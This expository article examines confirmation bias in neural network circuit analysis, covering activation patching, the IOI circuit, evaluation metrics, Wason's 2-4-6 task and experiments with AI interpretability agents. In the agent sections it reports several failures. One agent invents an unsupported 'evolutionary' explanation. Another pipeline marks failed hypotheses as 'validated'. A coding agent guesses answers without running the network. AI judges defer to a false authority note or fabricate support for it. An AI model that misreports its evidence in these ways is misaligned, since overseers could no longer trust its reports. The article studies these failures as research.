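# Confirmation bias in the search for neural network circuits

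## How circuits are found and where an expectation enters

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Engineers specify how the network learns but not the procedure it ends up using, so researchers have to work out that procedure from the network's internal numbers. Circuit analysis is one of the main methods. The analyst picks a behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name, looks for the few internal parts that produce it, and describes what each part does.

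Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, interpret and weigh evidence in favour of a hypothesis one already holds. In circuit analysis, it can affect which prompts an analyst writes, how they measure success, and which experiments they think to run. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, lists distinguishing accurate explanations from "artifacts of human-imposed narratives" as a key challenge.

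### Heads, MLPs and circuits

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each token position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe this list, the residual stream, as a shared channel that every layer reads from and adds to. Leaving out some rescaling, layer $\ell$ does this:

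$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream, and the other two terms are what the layer's attention module and its multilayer perceptron (MLP) add. The attention module has several attention heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head assigns weights to the tokens so far and brings in information from those with high weights; researchers say the head "attends" to them. Heads move information between positions, while an MLP transforms the information at each position separately. The numbers a component outputs on a given input are its activation.

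Because the contributions add up, an analyst can change one and recompute everything after it. In this research, a component is any part that an analyst can change separately, and a circuit is a subset of components and connections that researchers claim produces a given behaviour.

GPT-2 small, an old, small language model that circuit researchers still use heavily, has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Suppose a hypothetical analyst expects one of them to be a "negation head", a head that handles the word "not". Any numbers given for the analyst's results are also hypothetical.

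### Ablation and activation patching

The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes a component's contribution to see how the output changes. Zero ablation replaces the activation with zeros. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found this noisy, perhaps because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the average activation as an offset. They used mean ablation, which replaces the activation with its average over a set of reference prompts. This removes whatever varies across those prompts and keeps whatever they share, so the result depends a good deal on which prompts are chosen. If all of them contain "not", the average still carries the information that the sentence is negative, and ablating a real negation head might change very little.

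Activation patching replaces a component's activation with the one it had on a different prompt. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the method as three runs. In the clean run, our analyst gives the model "The door is not open. The door is" and stores the output of every head. The corrupted run uses the same text with "now" in place of "not". In the patched run, the analyst uses the corrupted text again but replaces one head's output with its stored output from the clean run.

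To compare the runs one needs a measure. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, its logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The logit difference (LD) is here the logit of "closed" minus the logit of "open". Zhang and Nanda normalise it so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

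Say the logit difference is 3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run. A difference of 3 makes "closed" about twenty times as probable as "open". Patching one head in the corrupted run raises the difference to −1.8. The effect is (−1.8 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.2, so patching this head alone recovers a fifth of the gap between the runs. The analyst repeats the patch for each of the other 143 heads and examines those with the largest effects.

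That number is easy to overinterpret. The same patch would score zero if answers were counted only as right or wrong, because at a logit difference of −1.8 "open" is still the likelier word. A patch that only disrupted the computation and left both words equally likely would bring the logit difference to 0 and score 0.5, well above the supposed negation head's score. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn of this false positive and advise checking the score of each answer separately.

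They also stress that a patch can only find parts that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" can find components that deal with the person but will miss those that deal with political leaders in general, because those components do the same thing on both prompts. In the door example the difference is "not" against "now", so a head that tracks words about time would pass this test just as well as one that tracks negation.

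The result also depends on the direction of the patch. Denoising copies clean activations into the corrupted run and tests whether a part is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies corrupted activations into the clean run and tests whether the part is necessary. If an output requires both A and B, restoring A alone leaves the output unchanged. If either one is enough, breaking A alone also leaves it unchanged. A contributes to the output in both cases, so an unchanged output does not show that the relevant information was elsewhere, although *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts the technique for non-experts, treats it as a sign that it was.

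### The IOI circuit

The best-known circuit in a language model is for indirect object identification (IOI), which Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to", the model should continue with "Mary". The team chose the task because it is linguistically meaningful and "admits an interpretable algorithm", in which the model finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the other. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong name 99.3% of the time, and the logit difference averaged 3.56.

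The task remains a standard test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that the model's accuracy is roughly 80%, and different prompts and stricter scoring presumably explain the gap. It uses IOI for practical reasons: the answer is a single token, the templates vary in controlled ways, and earlier work identifies which components to compare against. But because of that earlier work, anyone who reruns the task knows beforehand which heads to expect.

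Working back from the output, Wang and colleagues arrived at 26 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes.

| Role label | Claimed function |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | Detect that a name has occurred before |
| Previous token heads | Pass information about a token to the position after it |
| Induction heads | Signal the repetition by a second route, using the previous token heads |
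| S-inhibition heads | Steer the name movers away from the repeated name |
| Name mover heads | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | Push against the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | Take over when the name movers are gone |

The MLPs do not appear in this table because Wang and colleagues left a detailed investigation of them to future work. Knocking out any single MLP except the first left the model performing well, but knocking out all the MLPs after the first made it unable to do the task.

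### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Here $M$ is the whole model, $C$ is the circuit, and $F$ is the average logit difference on the task with everything outside the circuit mean-ablated. Wang and colleagues judge a circuit on three criteria.

*Faithfulness* requires $|F(M) - F(C)|$ to be small. For their circuit it is 0.46, or 13% of the model's score of 3.56, so the circuit keeps 87% of the model's performance, though this figure depends on the ablation method. *Completeness* requires $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ to be small for every subset $K$ of the circuit, meaning that the circuit and the model still perform similarly when both lose the same parts. This criterion is needed because models can be redundant. If a model runs two identical sub-circuits in parallel and either one suffices, an analyst who finds only one will measure perfect faithfulness despite missing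 half the mechanism. *Minimality* requires that the circuit contain no idle parts. For every component $v$ there must be some set $K$ of other circuit components such that $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large, meaning that removing $v$ makes a difference when $K$ has already been removed.

Completeness is a claim about every subset of a circuit, so the natural way to test it is to look for a subset that breaks it. The circuit seemed complete when Wang and colleagues tested random subsets and whole classes of heads. To their credit, they also ran a search aimed at making it fail, and reported gaps of up to 3.09, about as large as the circuit's entire performance. Minimality requires only one favourable set $K$ for each component, so the natural approach is to look for a set that works. Every head passed, though some had an effect of only 1% of the original logit difference,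 and for some $K$ had to be chosen carefully.

Most papers lead with faithfulness, which is a rather permissive score. A version of the IOI circuit without the backup and negative heads differed from the full model by only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, although it left out parts that the model uses. Because the score compares averages, it can also hide disagreement on individual prompts. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) points out that a circuit may give the right answer where the model gives a wrong one, and so miss whatever determined the model's choice. Replacing everything outside the circuit also changes the conditions under which the circuit runs. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) used controlled edits to produce pairs of equally large circuits in which the one that reproduced the intact model less well scored higher on faithfulness. These findings do not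 show whether any analyst has been biased, only that a biased analyst could have settled on a flawed circuit and still obtained a high score.

### A head that matters and a head with a role

If ablating head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9) damages performance on IOI, the result shows that the head matters but not that it is a name mover, which is a claim about what the head does. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly distinguishes whether a component causes a behaviour, which patching can answer, from which algorithm connects input to output. *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens*, a guide to judging claims in the field, calls inferring a component's role from its causal importance "the single most common silent overclaim". According to the guide, a role label needs its own evidence: weights that match the claimed function, no sign of the head performing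 that function on other inputs, and independently testable predictions.

Among the IOI labels, "name mover" is well supported, because it passed a test it could easily have failed. Wang and colleagues first found three heads with a strong direct effect on the output, saw that they attended mostly to the correct name, and named them on the hypothesis that they copy whatever they attend to. They then took the internal representation of a name, passed it through the weights with which the head writes its output, and checked whether the same name came out among the top five tokens. For all three heads it did more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

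Other labels in the same circuit rest on less evidence. For the duplicate token heads, Wang and colleagues checked attention patterns on random tokens and say they skipped further checks for lack of time. The induction heads took their name from earlier work, but they do something different in this circuit, and how they do it remained unexplained. The label "backup name mover" covers eight heads, of which four closely resemble name movers. Two more attend equally to both names, one favours the repeated name, and one seems to track the subjects of clauses. All eight directly affect the output once the name movers are removed, but the shared label suggests that they are more alike than they are.

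Role labels deserve this suspicion because they describe components in human terms. Researchers often choose a label by collecting the inputs that a component responds to most strongly and looking for what they have in common. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) object that this method relies on the interpreter's prior beliefs, and that people may project their own concepts onto a model that uses unfamiliar ones. They add that researchers have commonly treated hypotheses as conclusions.

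Our analyst could now make this mistake. One head out of 144 has an effect of 0.2 and attends to "not", so "negation head" is a fair hypothesis. But the label also implies three things that the patching experiment did not test: that the head should respond to "never" and "isn't", that it should contribute to the opposite meaning rather than merely suppress a recent word, and that it should be inactive when a sentence contains no negation.

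### The workflow, and the decision to stop

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) looked at how several research groups had found their circuits and described a common three-step workflow. A researcher's expectation can enter at each step.

**1. The analyst chooses a behaviour, a dataset and a metric.** One study in their survey gave GPT-2 small sentences like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" and measured how much more probability the model put on endings above 17 than on the rest. Researchers usually prefer a sharply defined behaviour because its circuit will be easier to interpret. This is sensible, but it favours tasks that people already know a neat way to solve, such as IOI. The negation analyst will write sentences with "not" and an adjective that has a clear opposite, and may never think of "hardly". Dropping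 the prompts that the model gets wrong would also remove the most informative failures.

**2. Choose a level of detail.** The units may be whole heads and MLPs, or single neurons, with or without a separate unit for each token position. Someone who expects a negation *head* will naturally look among heads. If the MLPs are mostly responsible for turning "not open" into "closed", a search restricted to heads cannot show this and will still return the best head.

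**3. Patch and prune.** The analyst replaces activations, removes the components and connections that seem unimportant, and repeats. This requires choosing a corrupted prompt, a direction of patching, and a cut-off below which effects are ignored. Zhang and Nanda found little agreement in the literature on such choices, and papers tended to use their own corrupted prompts and metrics. An analyst who favours a particular head can therefore choose the variant that makes it stand out and still defend each choice.

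Conmy and colleagues automated the third step with an algorithm called ACDC. It works backwards from the output and deletes each connection whose removal changes the model's predictions by less than a set threshold. For the task with the years, it kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and people had already found all 68 by hand. The algorithm does the pruning, but the analyst still chooses the dataset, the metric, the level of detail and the threshold. Conmy and colleagues also tested the algorithm against published circuits, so if an earlier analyst's expectation had distorted one of those circuits, reproducing the distortion would count as success.

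Researchers repeat the three steps with a slightly different dataset or level of detail, Conmy and colleagues write, "until they are satisfied with the explanation of the circuit components". This seems an accurate description of exploratory research, which nobody could do under a rigid rule, but whether researchers are satisfied, and so when they stop, depends on what they expected. The analyst has a reason to try another set of prompts if the head fails on the first, but no obvious reason to go on if it succeeds. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of a misleading success, the chance of at least one such success in ten attempts is about 65%.

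Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two kinds of experiment that tend to get mixed up in the loop. Exploratory patching is used to find candidates, usually by testing one component at a time, and they recommend narrow variations of the prompt for it. Confirmatory patching is used to test a finished hypothesis, and for this they recommend a wide range of prompts that varies everything the hypothesis mentions. If the negation analyst reports the results from the narrow door sentences as confirmation, the analyst is treating an exploratory result as a confirmatory one without any new evidence.

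### Parts first or algorithm first

In the workflow above, the analyst finds the parts and then interprets them. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call this strategy "where-then-what". They contrast it with "what-then-where", in which the analyst proposes an algorithm and then looks for a place in the network that implements it. Sharkey and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, between finding roles for components and finding components for given roles.

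A what-then-where search needs an alignment map, a function that translates the network's activations into the variables of the proposed algorithm. For IOI, one such variable might be "the repeated name". The analyst takes one prompt that repeats John and another that repeats Mary, then swaps the internal states thought to hold this variable. The algorithm predicts how each swap will change the output. The interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps that produce the predicted output.

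Here the expectation enters openly, at the start. Every test needs a hypothesis, so this is not a fault in itself, but it matters which alternatives are tested the same way, because an IIA of 0.9 for the favoured algorithm is not evidence against an alternative that nobody tested. Méloux and colleagues note that no systematic method exists for choosing the candidate algorithms; researchers have proposed a few by hand.

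The where-then-what strategy, which locates components before interpreting them, only partly avoids this. Analysts still choose the behaviour before any patching, and they later interpret the parts using concepts they already have. In practice, researchers also mix the strategies. Wang and colleagues located attention heads by patching, but they had chosen the task because a readable algorithm for it was available.

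### What confirmation bias is not

Several other things can produce the same unreliable circuit, and the evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

Fraud requires intent to deceive others, as when an analyst invents the value 0.2 or reports that the head works while knowing that it fails. Confirmation bias affects sincere analysts just as much, even when they report every number honestly.

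An analyst who runs ten sets of prompts and shows only the best three is cherry-picking from existing results. This may be deliberate, or it may be a form of confirmation bias. Confirmation bias can also act earlier, when the analyst is thinking of prompts to test. An analyst who only thought of sentences with "not" has no unfavourable results to leave out, because they never ran the experiment that would have produced them.

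Forking paths are the many defensible choices an analyst can make after seeing some of the data, such as which metric or cut-off to use or which prompts to exclude. They raise the chance of a favourable result even for an analyst who has no preferred hypothesis and would be glad to find any head with a clear role. Confirmation bias steers these choices towards finding a negation head in particular.

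Non-identifiability means that the chosen evidence does not single out one explanation, because two different circuits, or two different readings of the same circuit, pass every test equally well. It depends on the network and the criteria, not on anyone's expectations, so even an unbiased analyst would have no grounds for choosing between the explanations. An analyst can also be biased when only one explanation survives proper testing, but further tests should then expose the error. When several explanations fit, even a well-run test may let the expected one pass. Méloux and colleagues cite psychological work on people's preference for a single coherent explanation and their wish for a definite conclusion. This work gives some reason to think that an analyst who has found one explanation that fits will not look for another.

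## Experiments on how people and AI agents test a hypothesis

Psychologists have long studied how people test hypotheses, usually with small puzzles whose answer the experimenter knows. More recently, researchers have built AI agents that explain the components of a circuit and leave a written record of their guesses and tests. Neither line of research includes observations of human circuit analysts, so applying the findings to them takes some care.

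### Wason's 2-4-6 task

In *Failure to Eliminate Hypotheses in a Conceptual Task*, Wason (1960) told 29 young adults that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three numbers, or triples. For each triple, they wrote down why they had chosen it, and the experimenter told them whether it fitted the rule. They were to announce a rule only when they were highly confident, and they could continue testing if it was wrong.

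The rule was "increasing numbers". Most people who try this task first think of something narrower, like "increasing by 2", and propose triples that fit their guess, such as 6, 8, 10 and 20, 22, 24. The answer is yes every time, so they grow confident. Only six of Wason's 29 participants got the rule right without announcing a wrong one first. Thirteen announced one wrong rule, nine announced two or more, and one never reached a conclusion.

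The confirming triples mislead because both rules predict the same answer. For 6, 8, 10:

$$\frac{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{increasing by 2})}{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{increasing})} = \frac{1}{1} = 1$$

A ratio of 1 means that the answer doesn't change the odds between the two rules, no matter how many such answers the tester collects. These answers can rule out other rules, as a "yes" to 6, 8, 10 rules out "numbers below 7", but both the correct rule and the tester's wrong guess remain possible.

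### When a positive test can expose an error

In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, Klayman and Ha (1987) call this habit the positive test strategy, which means testing a hypothesis mainly on cases where it predicts the effect will occur. A negative test uses a case where the hypothesis predicts the effect will not occur, such as 2, 4, 7 for someone whose hypothesis is "increasing by 2". Klayman and Ha object to treating the habit as a wish to protect one's beliefs. Someone who proposes 6, 8, 10 is taking a real risk as far as they know, because a "no" would refute their guess.

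Whether a "no" is possible depends on how the guess relates to the true rule, which the tester doesn't know. Klayman and Ha work through the possibilities for the guess "increasing by 2":

| True rule | The guess is | Can a positive test refute it? | Can a negative test refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | Too narrow | No | Yes, with 2, 4, 7 |
| Three even numbers | Partly right | Yes, with 1, 3, 5 | Yes, with 4, 6, 2 |
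| Consecutive even numbers | Too broad | Yes, with 1, 3, 5 | No |

Wason deliberately designed his task to fit the first row. If the triples use only whole numbers from 1 to 10, there are 1,000 of them, of which 120 are increasing (the true rule) and 6 increase by 2 (the tester's guess). All 6 positive tests return "yes", so a tester could run every one and still believe the wrong rule. Of the 994 negative tests, 114 return an unexpected "yes", so a tester who picked negative tests at random would discover the mistake about once in every nine tries.

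More generally, let $h$ be the share of all cases that the guess covers, $t$ the share that the true rule covers, and $o$ the share that both cover. For cases picked at random, the chances of refuting a wrong guess are:

$$P(\text{refute} \mid \text{positive test}) = \frac{h - o}{h} \qquad P(\text{refute} \mid \text{negative test}) = \frac{t - o}{1 - h}$$

When the guess is too narrow, $o = h$ and the first expression is zero. But if the guess and the true rule each cover 1% of cases and overlap on half of those, a positive test refutes the guess 50% of the time and a negative test only about 0.5% of the time. If planets were rare, an astronomer with a theory about which stars have them would waste years looking at the stars the theory rules out. Klayman and Ha therefore defend positive testing as a good rule of thumb under realistic conditions, while accepting that it can fail badly.

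People did much better in a version of Wason's task in which Tweney and colleagues (1980) labelled increasing triples "DAX" and all others "MED", instead of answering yes or no. Participants ran even fewer negative tests than usual, but they treated DAX and MED as two rules and looked for examples of each. An example of what they thought was MED was also a negative test of their idea of DAX. People seem to find it easier to test a rival hypothesis than to try to disprove their own.

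Circuit analysts normally test hypotheses they came up with themselves, which may also affect how they test them. *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* (1989) reports that undergraduates consistently tried to disconfirm a hypothesis when they only had to assess it, but switched to a different strategy when they also had to generate it.

### Testing the negation head

The same analysis applies to the hypothetical "negation head" from the previous section. If the label is right, the head pushes the model towards the opposite adjective when a sentence negates an adjective, and only then. In each example below, the first sentence is followed by "The door is", and the analyst ablates the head to measure its effect.

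| First sentence | Kind of test | Result that would count against the label |
|---|---|---|
| The door is not open. | Positive | No push towards "closed" |
| The door is never open. | Positive | No push towards "closed" |
| The door isn't open. | Positive | No push towards "closed" |
| The door is now open. | Negative | A push away from "open" |
| The door is not only open but wide open. | Negative | A push towards "closed" |

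The first sentence is now a weak test of the label, because the analyst used it to find the head. Replacing "door" with "window" adds little. The sentences with "never" and "isn't" are also positive tests, but they are useful because they will show that the label is too broad if the head responds only to the word "not".

Now suppose that the head dampens whichever adjective came last, negated or not. The label is then too narrow. Every negated sentence the analyst tries will show the head pushing away from "open", so, like the triple 6, 8, 10, it will fit the hypothesis without revealing that the hypothesis is too narrow. Only a sentence without negation can show the problem. Scoring "open" and "closed" separately would help here too. The last sentence in the table contains "not" but says that the door is open, so it distinguishes a head that reacts to the word "not" from one that tracks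 the meaning.

The analyst needs both kinds of test because they do not know whether the label is too broad or too narrow. Ablation results are also harder to interpret than the answers Wason's participants got, because an ablation gives a number rather than a clear yes or no. If the head has an effect of 0.2 on "not" sentences and 0.05 on "now" sentences, the analyst can call the second effect noise or a refutation, depending on whether they like the label. With preregistration, the analyst would at least have to choose a cut-off before seeing the number.

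### Seventy teams and one set of brain scans

The effect of such choices is easier to see in brain imaging, where researchers have given the same data to many teams. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) distributed functional brain scans of 108 people performing a task about decisions under risk, and seventy teams tested the same nine hypotheses. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* describes each hypothesis as a yes/no question about whether a particular brain region showed significant activity in relation to a particular feature of the task. The teams received the raw data, with a preprocessed version if they wanted it, and chose their own analysis.

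Their results differed. *Successful reproduction of a large EEG study across software packages* gives this as a reason researchers have since launched similar projects for EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity. In *One data set, many analysts*, Kummerfeld and Jones (2023) call such differences the "many-analysts" problem and point out that readers often cannot tell how researchers made their choices.

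The study is good evidence of analytic freedom. Every team had the same data and hypotheses, so the differences must have come from what the teams did with them, including any mistakes. Circuit analysts arguably have more freedom, since they also choose the behaviour, write the prompts and frame the hypothesis.

The disagreement among the seventy teams is much weaker evidence of confirmation bias. Teams with no preference could disagree because they made different reasonable choices, while teams that all expected the same result could skew their analyses toward it and agree. To detect confirmation bias, the organisers would have had to vary what the teams expected, for instance by telling half of them that earlier work had found activity in a region and the other half that it had not.

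### Agents that explain circuit components

AI agents make the testing process easier to inspect. An early example is MAIA (2024). *AnyBottle* (2026) describes it as designing and running a series of experiments on a concept inside a model before settling on a description. Later agents do the same for the components of a circuit.

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an AI agent on the language model Claude Opus 4.1. They gave it 20 prompts from a task and the components that earlier researchers had placed in the circuit, and asked it to work out what each component does. It could look at attention patterns, patch activations, and use the logit lens, which shows which words a component's output makes more likely. In each round the agent interpreted the latest results, wrote down three to five hypotheses and designed new experiments,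 and it decided when to stop.

The agent did not rely only on positive tests. For the IOI task, it also tried verbs other than "give", sentences in which both people act, and sentences about companies instead of people. It said it ran the company test "to confirm it's about syntactic roles", but the test could have refuted this. In a run on head 9.9, one of the IOI name movers, the agent concluded that the head responds only to human names, not to companies. An agent can evidently talk about confirming a hypothesis while running an experiment that could refute it, so its wording is a poor guide to whether it is biased.

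The same final answer also shows how easily a language model produces an explanation without evidence. The agent wrote that the head's specialisation "makes evolutionary sense" because human social interactions follow predictable patterns, but none of its experiments had anything to do with that. Its instructions may also have encouraged neat explanations. They required one unified hypothesis covering most of the prompts, which makes it hard to report that a component does two unrelated things.

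Haklay and colleagues compared the agent's descriptions with those in the original papers for six circuits, using another language model, GPT-5, to judge whether they matched. The agent did fairly well but did not consistently match the human analyses. Although it made an average of 14.2 tool calls per component, it did no better overall than a simpler system that received one fixed batch of results and had to answer immediately.

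One explanation is that the extra experiments were uninformative, and another is that agreement with published labels is a bad measure of their value. Claude could list the IOI heads and their roles from memory, and GPT-5 could recall parts of the circuit. Claude never mentioned during the analysis that it recognised the task. An agent that remembers the published answer starts with a very strong expectation, so a high score may only mean that it found what it expected.

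To see how much the agent depended on its evidence, Haklay and colleagues gradually replaced the real results on the IOI task with shuffled ones:

$$\text{result shown} = (1 - \alpha) \cdot \text{real result} + \alpha \cdot \text{shuffled result}$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the agent saw the real results, and at $\alpha = 1$ it saw only shuffled ones. Its accuracy fell substantially once $\alpha$ exceeded 0.7, so it was not just reciting the paper. Below that level accuracy hardly changed, which is harder to interpret. If the logit lens gives the right name a probability of 0.9, then at $\alpha = 0.7$ the agent would still see about 0.27 for that name, next to a random word with about 0.63. A careful analyst could pick out the name because it appears in the prompt, but an agent that already knew what to look for could pick it out too.

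### Expert explanations as an answer key

Scoring an agent against published explanations also assumes that those explanations are right. Haklay and colleagues checked some of the explanations that the agent disagreed with. Earlier researchers had labelled head 2.6 as a previous token head in Pythia-160M, another small language model. Across 150 examples from a large collection of text, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. The label might still be right for the IOI prompts it was made for, but the agent's own experiments did not consistently show the pattern either.

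The second case concerns the entity-tracking task, in which a model reads which object is in which box and then completes a sentence such as "Box C contains the". The original paper described 40 heads of LLaMA-7B as "value fetchers", which find the right object and copy it to the output. Haklay and colleagues tested all 40 on 500 examples. Only 12 attended most to the correct object in more than half of the examples, and one did so in 2%. Another head's output most strongly favoured a wrong object from the prompt 66% of the time.

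The label still has some value. When Haklay and colleagues replaced a head's activation with one from another prompt, the correct object's probability seldom rose noticeably, so few of the heads seem to lower that probability. The label describes the group better than it describes many of its members, much like "backup name mover" in the IOI circuit.

Weight-swapping experiments also give some independent support for the experts' groupings. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should leave the model's output almost unchanged. Haklay and colleagues used this idea to define a score between −1 and 1, which is high when the heads in a group are more interchangeable with each other than with heads in other groups. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the published groups scored 0.21, compared with −0.28 for random groups. The published groups scored higher than random groups in all five tasks,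 though in one task they scored only 0.02. This suggests that experts are reasonably good at seeing which heads belong together. The score can't show whether they named the groups correctly, because it would be the same whatever the groups were called.

Published explanations are therefore usable but imperfect for grading an agent's answers, because an agent may be right to disagree with one or may have copied its mistake. These flaws don't establish that the human experts were biased. A label can fit a group of components loosely because the experts expected to find that role, but also because they tested too few prompts or needed a short name for a mixed group.

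### Do agents abandon refuted hypotheses?

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, avoided the answer-key problem by using networks whose workings they already knew. They took 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to implement known programs, and labelled 163 components by tracing each one back to the program. They left out indirect object identification (IOI) in case the agents remembered it.

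The agent HyVE observes a component, proposes a hypothesis and then tests it with an intervention such as ablation or patching. The same language model that proposed the hypothesis decides whether the result supports or refutes it, which clearly leaves room for bias. To partly guard against this, the model is instructed to choose "refute" when a result is ambiguous. After a refutation, HyVE adds the failed claim to the prompt for the next attempt.

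The process worked in a case from a larger model, Llama-3-8B, which was adding three numbers, $A + B + C$. HyVE hypothesised that head 16.1 was a main carrier of $C$, but rejected this when ablating the head did not reduce accuracy. It then proposed that the head was a backup. Calling a component a backup can excuse any ablation that has no effect, but HyVE used the idea to make a new prediction that ablating head 16.1 would reduce accuracy once two stronger heads were disabled. The prediction was correct, and in Khan and colleagues' own measurements accuracy fell from 41% to 12%.

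So an agent can give up a refuted hypothesis, at least when its workflow requires a new one. But HyVE allows only three attempts per component. If none succeeds, it keeps the most recent hypothesis as a tentative explanation, gives it a role label and includes it in the summary of the circuit. The standard prompt for that summary describes all components as "validated". A claim that failed its test can end up in the final account because the designers needed an entry for every component, even if the model has no bias toward that claim.

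More often, the tests were too weak to refute much. Human raters scored how directly each planned experiment tested its hypothesis, from 0 to 2. Khan and colleagues ran HyVE with four language models, and the average scores ranged from 0.71 for Qwen-3-Coder to 1.71 for GPT-5.4. The raters often disagreed on this score, so small differences mean little. By contrast, the three stronger models' hypotheses almost always followed from what the agent had observed.

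One of the networks reads a sequence of letters and outputs the fraction so far that are "x", so "c, x, a" gives 0, 1/2, 1/3. One head computes this by attending equally to all the positions so far and averaging a signal that marks each "x". An agent described the fraction correctly but wrongly claimed that the head attends more to the "x" positions. One validation plan was to ablate the head and see whether the output changed with the running fraction. The output should change under either attention pattern, so this plan, like the 6, 8, 10 test, could not have caught the error.

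Testing helped somewhat. When Khan and colleagues removed the validation stage, the share of tasks that the agents identified correctly fell by 1 to 14 percentage points, depending on the language model. They also ran Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, on 31 of the tasks without imposing the workflow. It matched HyVE's accuracy but performed a causal intervention in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in 4 it guessed the task from the examples without loading the network. Correct answers reached without an intervention are weak evidence that an agent would notice a wrong one.

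These failures look like confirmation bias, but the experiment cannot distinguish bias from lack of skill. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, yet only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded. An agent may choose an uninformative ablation because it favours its hypothesis, or because ablation is the easiest experiment to program.

### What carries over to human analysts

To isolate bias, an experiment has to change what the tester expects and keep everything else the same. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, come close to this with AI judges, which use tools to check whether another agent has completed a task. Before the judges began, some received a false note attributed to an authority. The note had no bearing on the correct verdict, but it overturned up to 40% of the verdicts a judge had previously got right, even though the judge gathered decisive evidence.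 Some judges stopped at the first sign that the note was right. Others invented support for it, or reached the correct conclusion but then deferred to the note.

The judges that stopped early are the closest parallel to an analyst who stops searching once the expected attention head appears. Deferring to an authority is a different failing, and judging completed tasks differs from explaining circuits. Still, these results are better evidence that an expectation can change a conclusion than the two studies of circuit agents, because neither study varied what the agent expected.

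None of the experiments described here had human circuit analysts as subjects. The psychological work applies to them mainly through the logic of its tests. If a label is too narrow, a positive test cannot expose the error, whether an undergraduate or an experienced researcher runs it. The analysis of the negation head depends only on this logic.

The error rates in these experiments do not carry over to people who analyse neural network circuits. Twenty-two of Wason's 29 participants announced at least one wrong rule, but he had chosen a rule that would mislead them. They also worked alone on an abstract puzzle, whereas analysts have training, colleagues and months to think of a better test. Klayman and Ha cite evidence that people test more widely when they have enough opportunities and no pressure to decide quickly, which should favour the analysts. On the other hand, analysts have usually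 invented the hypothesis themselves and may want to publish it.

Their task also differs in ways that could make bias harder to correct. Wason's puzzle had one right answer, and the experimenter's replies were always accurate. In a circuit, the effect of a patch is a matter of degree, and several descriptions of the same head may be partly true. Researchers could study this with networks like those of Khan and colleagues, where the right answer is known. They could tell different analysts to expect different roles for the same component, then record which prompts each analyst writes and when they stop testing.

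## Why theory predicts that some component will fit

A large network can contain several parts that match an analyst's hypothesis, even a wrong one. There are four reasons to expect this. Analysts search through many components. Networks often contain redundant mechanisms. Some methods for matching a network to an algorithm are flexible enough to match almost anything. An optimiser that searches for a direction with a large effect can find one that the network never uses.

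### Searching through many heads

Suppose the negation analyst gives every head in GPT-2 small the same test, such as whether it attends to "not" and pushes towards the opposite adjective. Suppose also that a head unrelated to negation passes by chance 5% of the time. That rate is an assumption, borrowed from the usual threshold in statistics, and the real one will depend on the test. If no head handles negation, the expected number of false matches is:

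$$144 \times 0.05 = 7.2$$

Each head has a 0.95 chance of failing the test. If the tests are independent, the chance that all 144 heads fail is $0.95^{144}$, so:

$$P(\text{at least one false match}) = 1 - 0.95^{144} \approx 0.9994$$

The analyst would therefore find a "negation head" about 99.9% of the time in a model that has none. The 99.9% figure assumes that the tests are independent, though the expected number of 7.2 does not depend on this. Heads read from the same residual stream and are tested on the same prompts, so their results will be partly correlated. If the 144 heads behaved like 20 independent groups, with the heads in each group passing or failing together, the chance of at least one false match would fall to 64%.

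Even if a real negation head existed, about seven other heads would pass with it, so a randomly chosen passing head would have roughly a one in eight chance of being the real one.

Each additional metric gives every head another chance to pass. With three independent metrics, an unrelated head passes at least one of them with probability $1 - 0.95^3 \approx 0.143$, and the expected number of matching heads rises to about 20.5. In practice the metrics are correlated, since a head that changes the logit difference will usually also change the probability of the answer, so the expected number should lie between 7.2 and 20.5.

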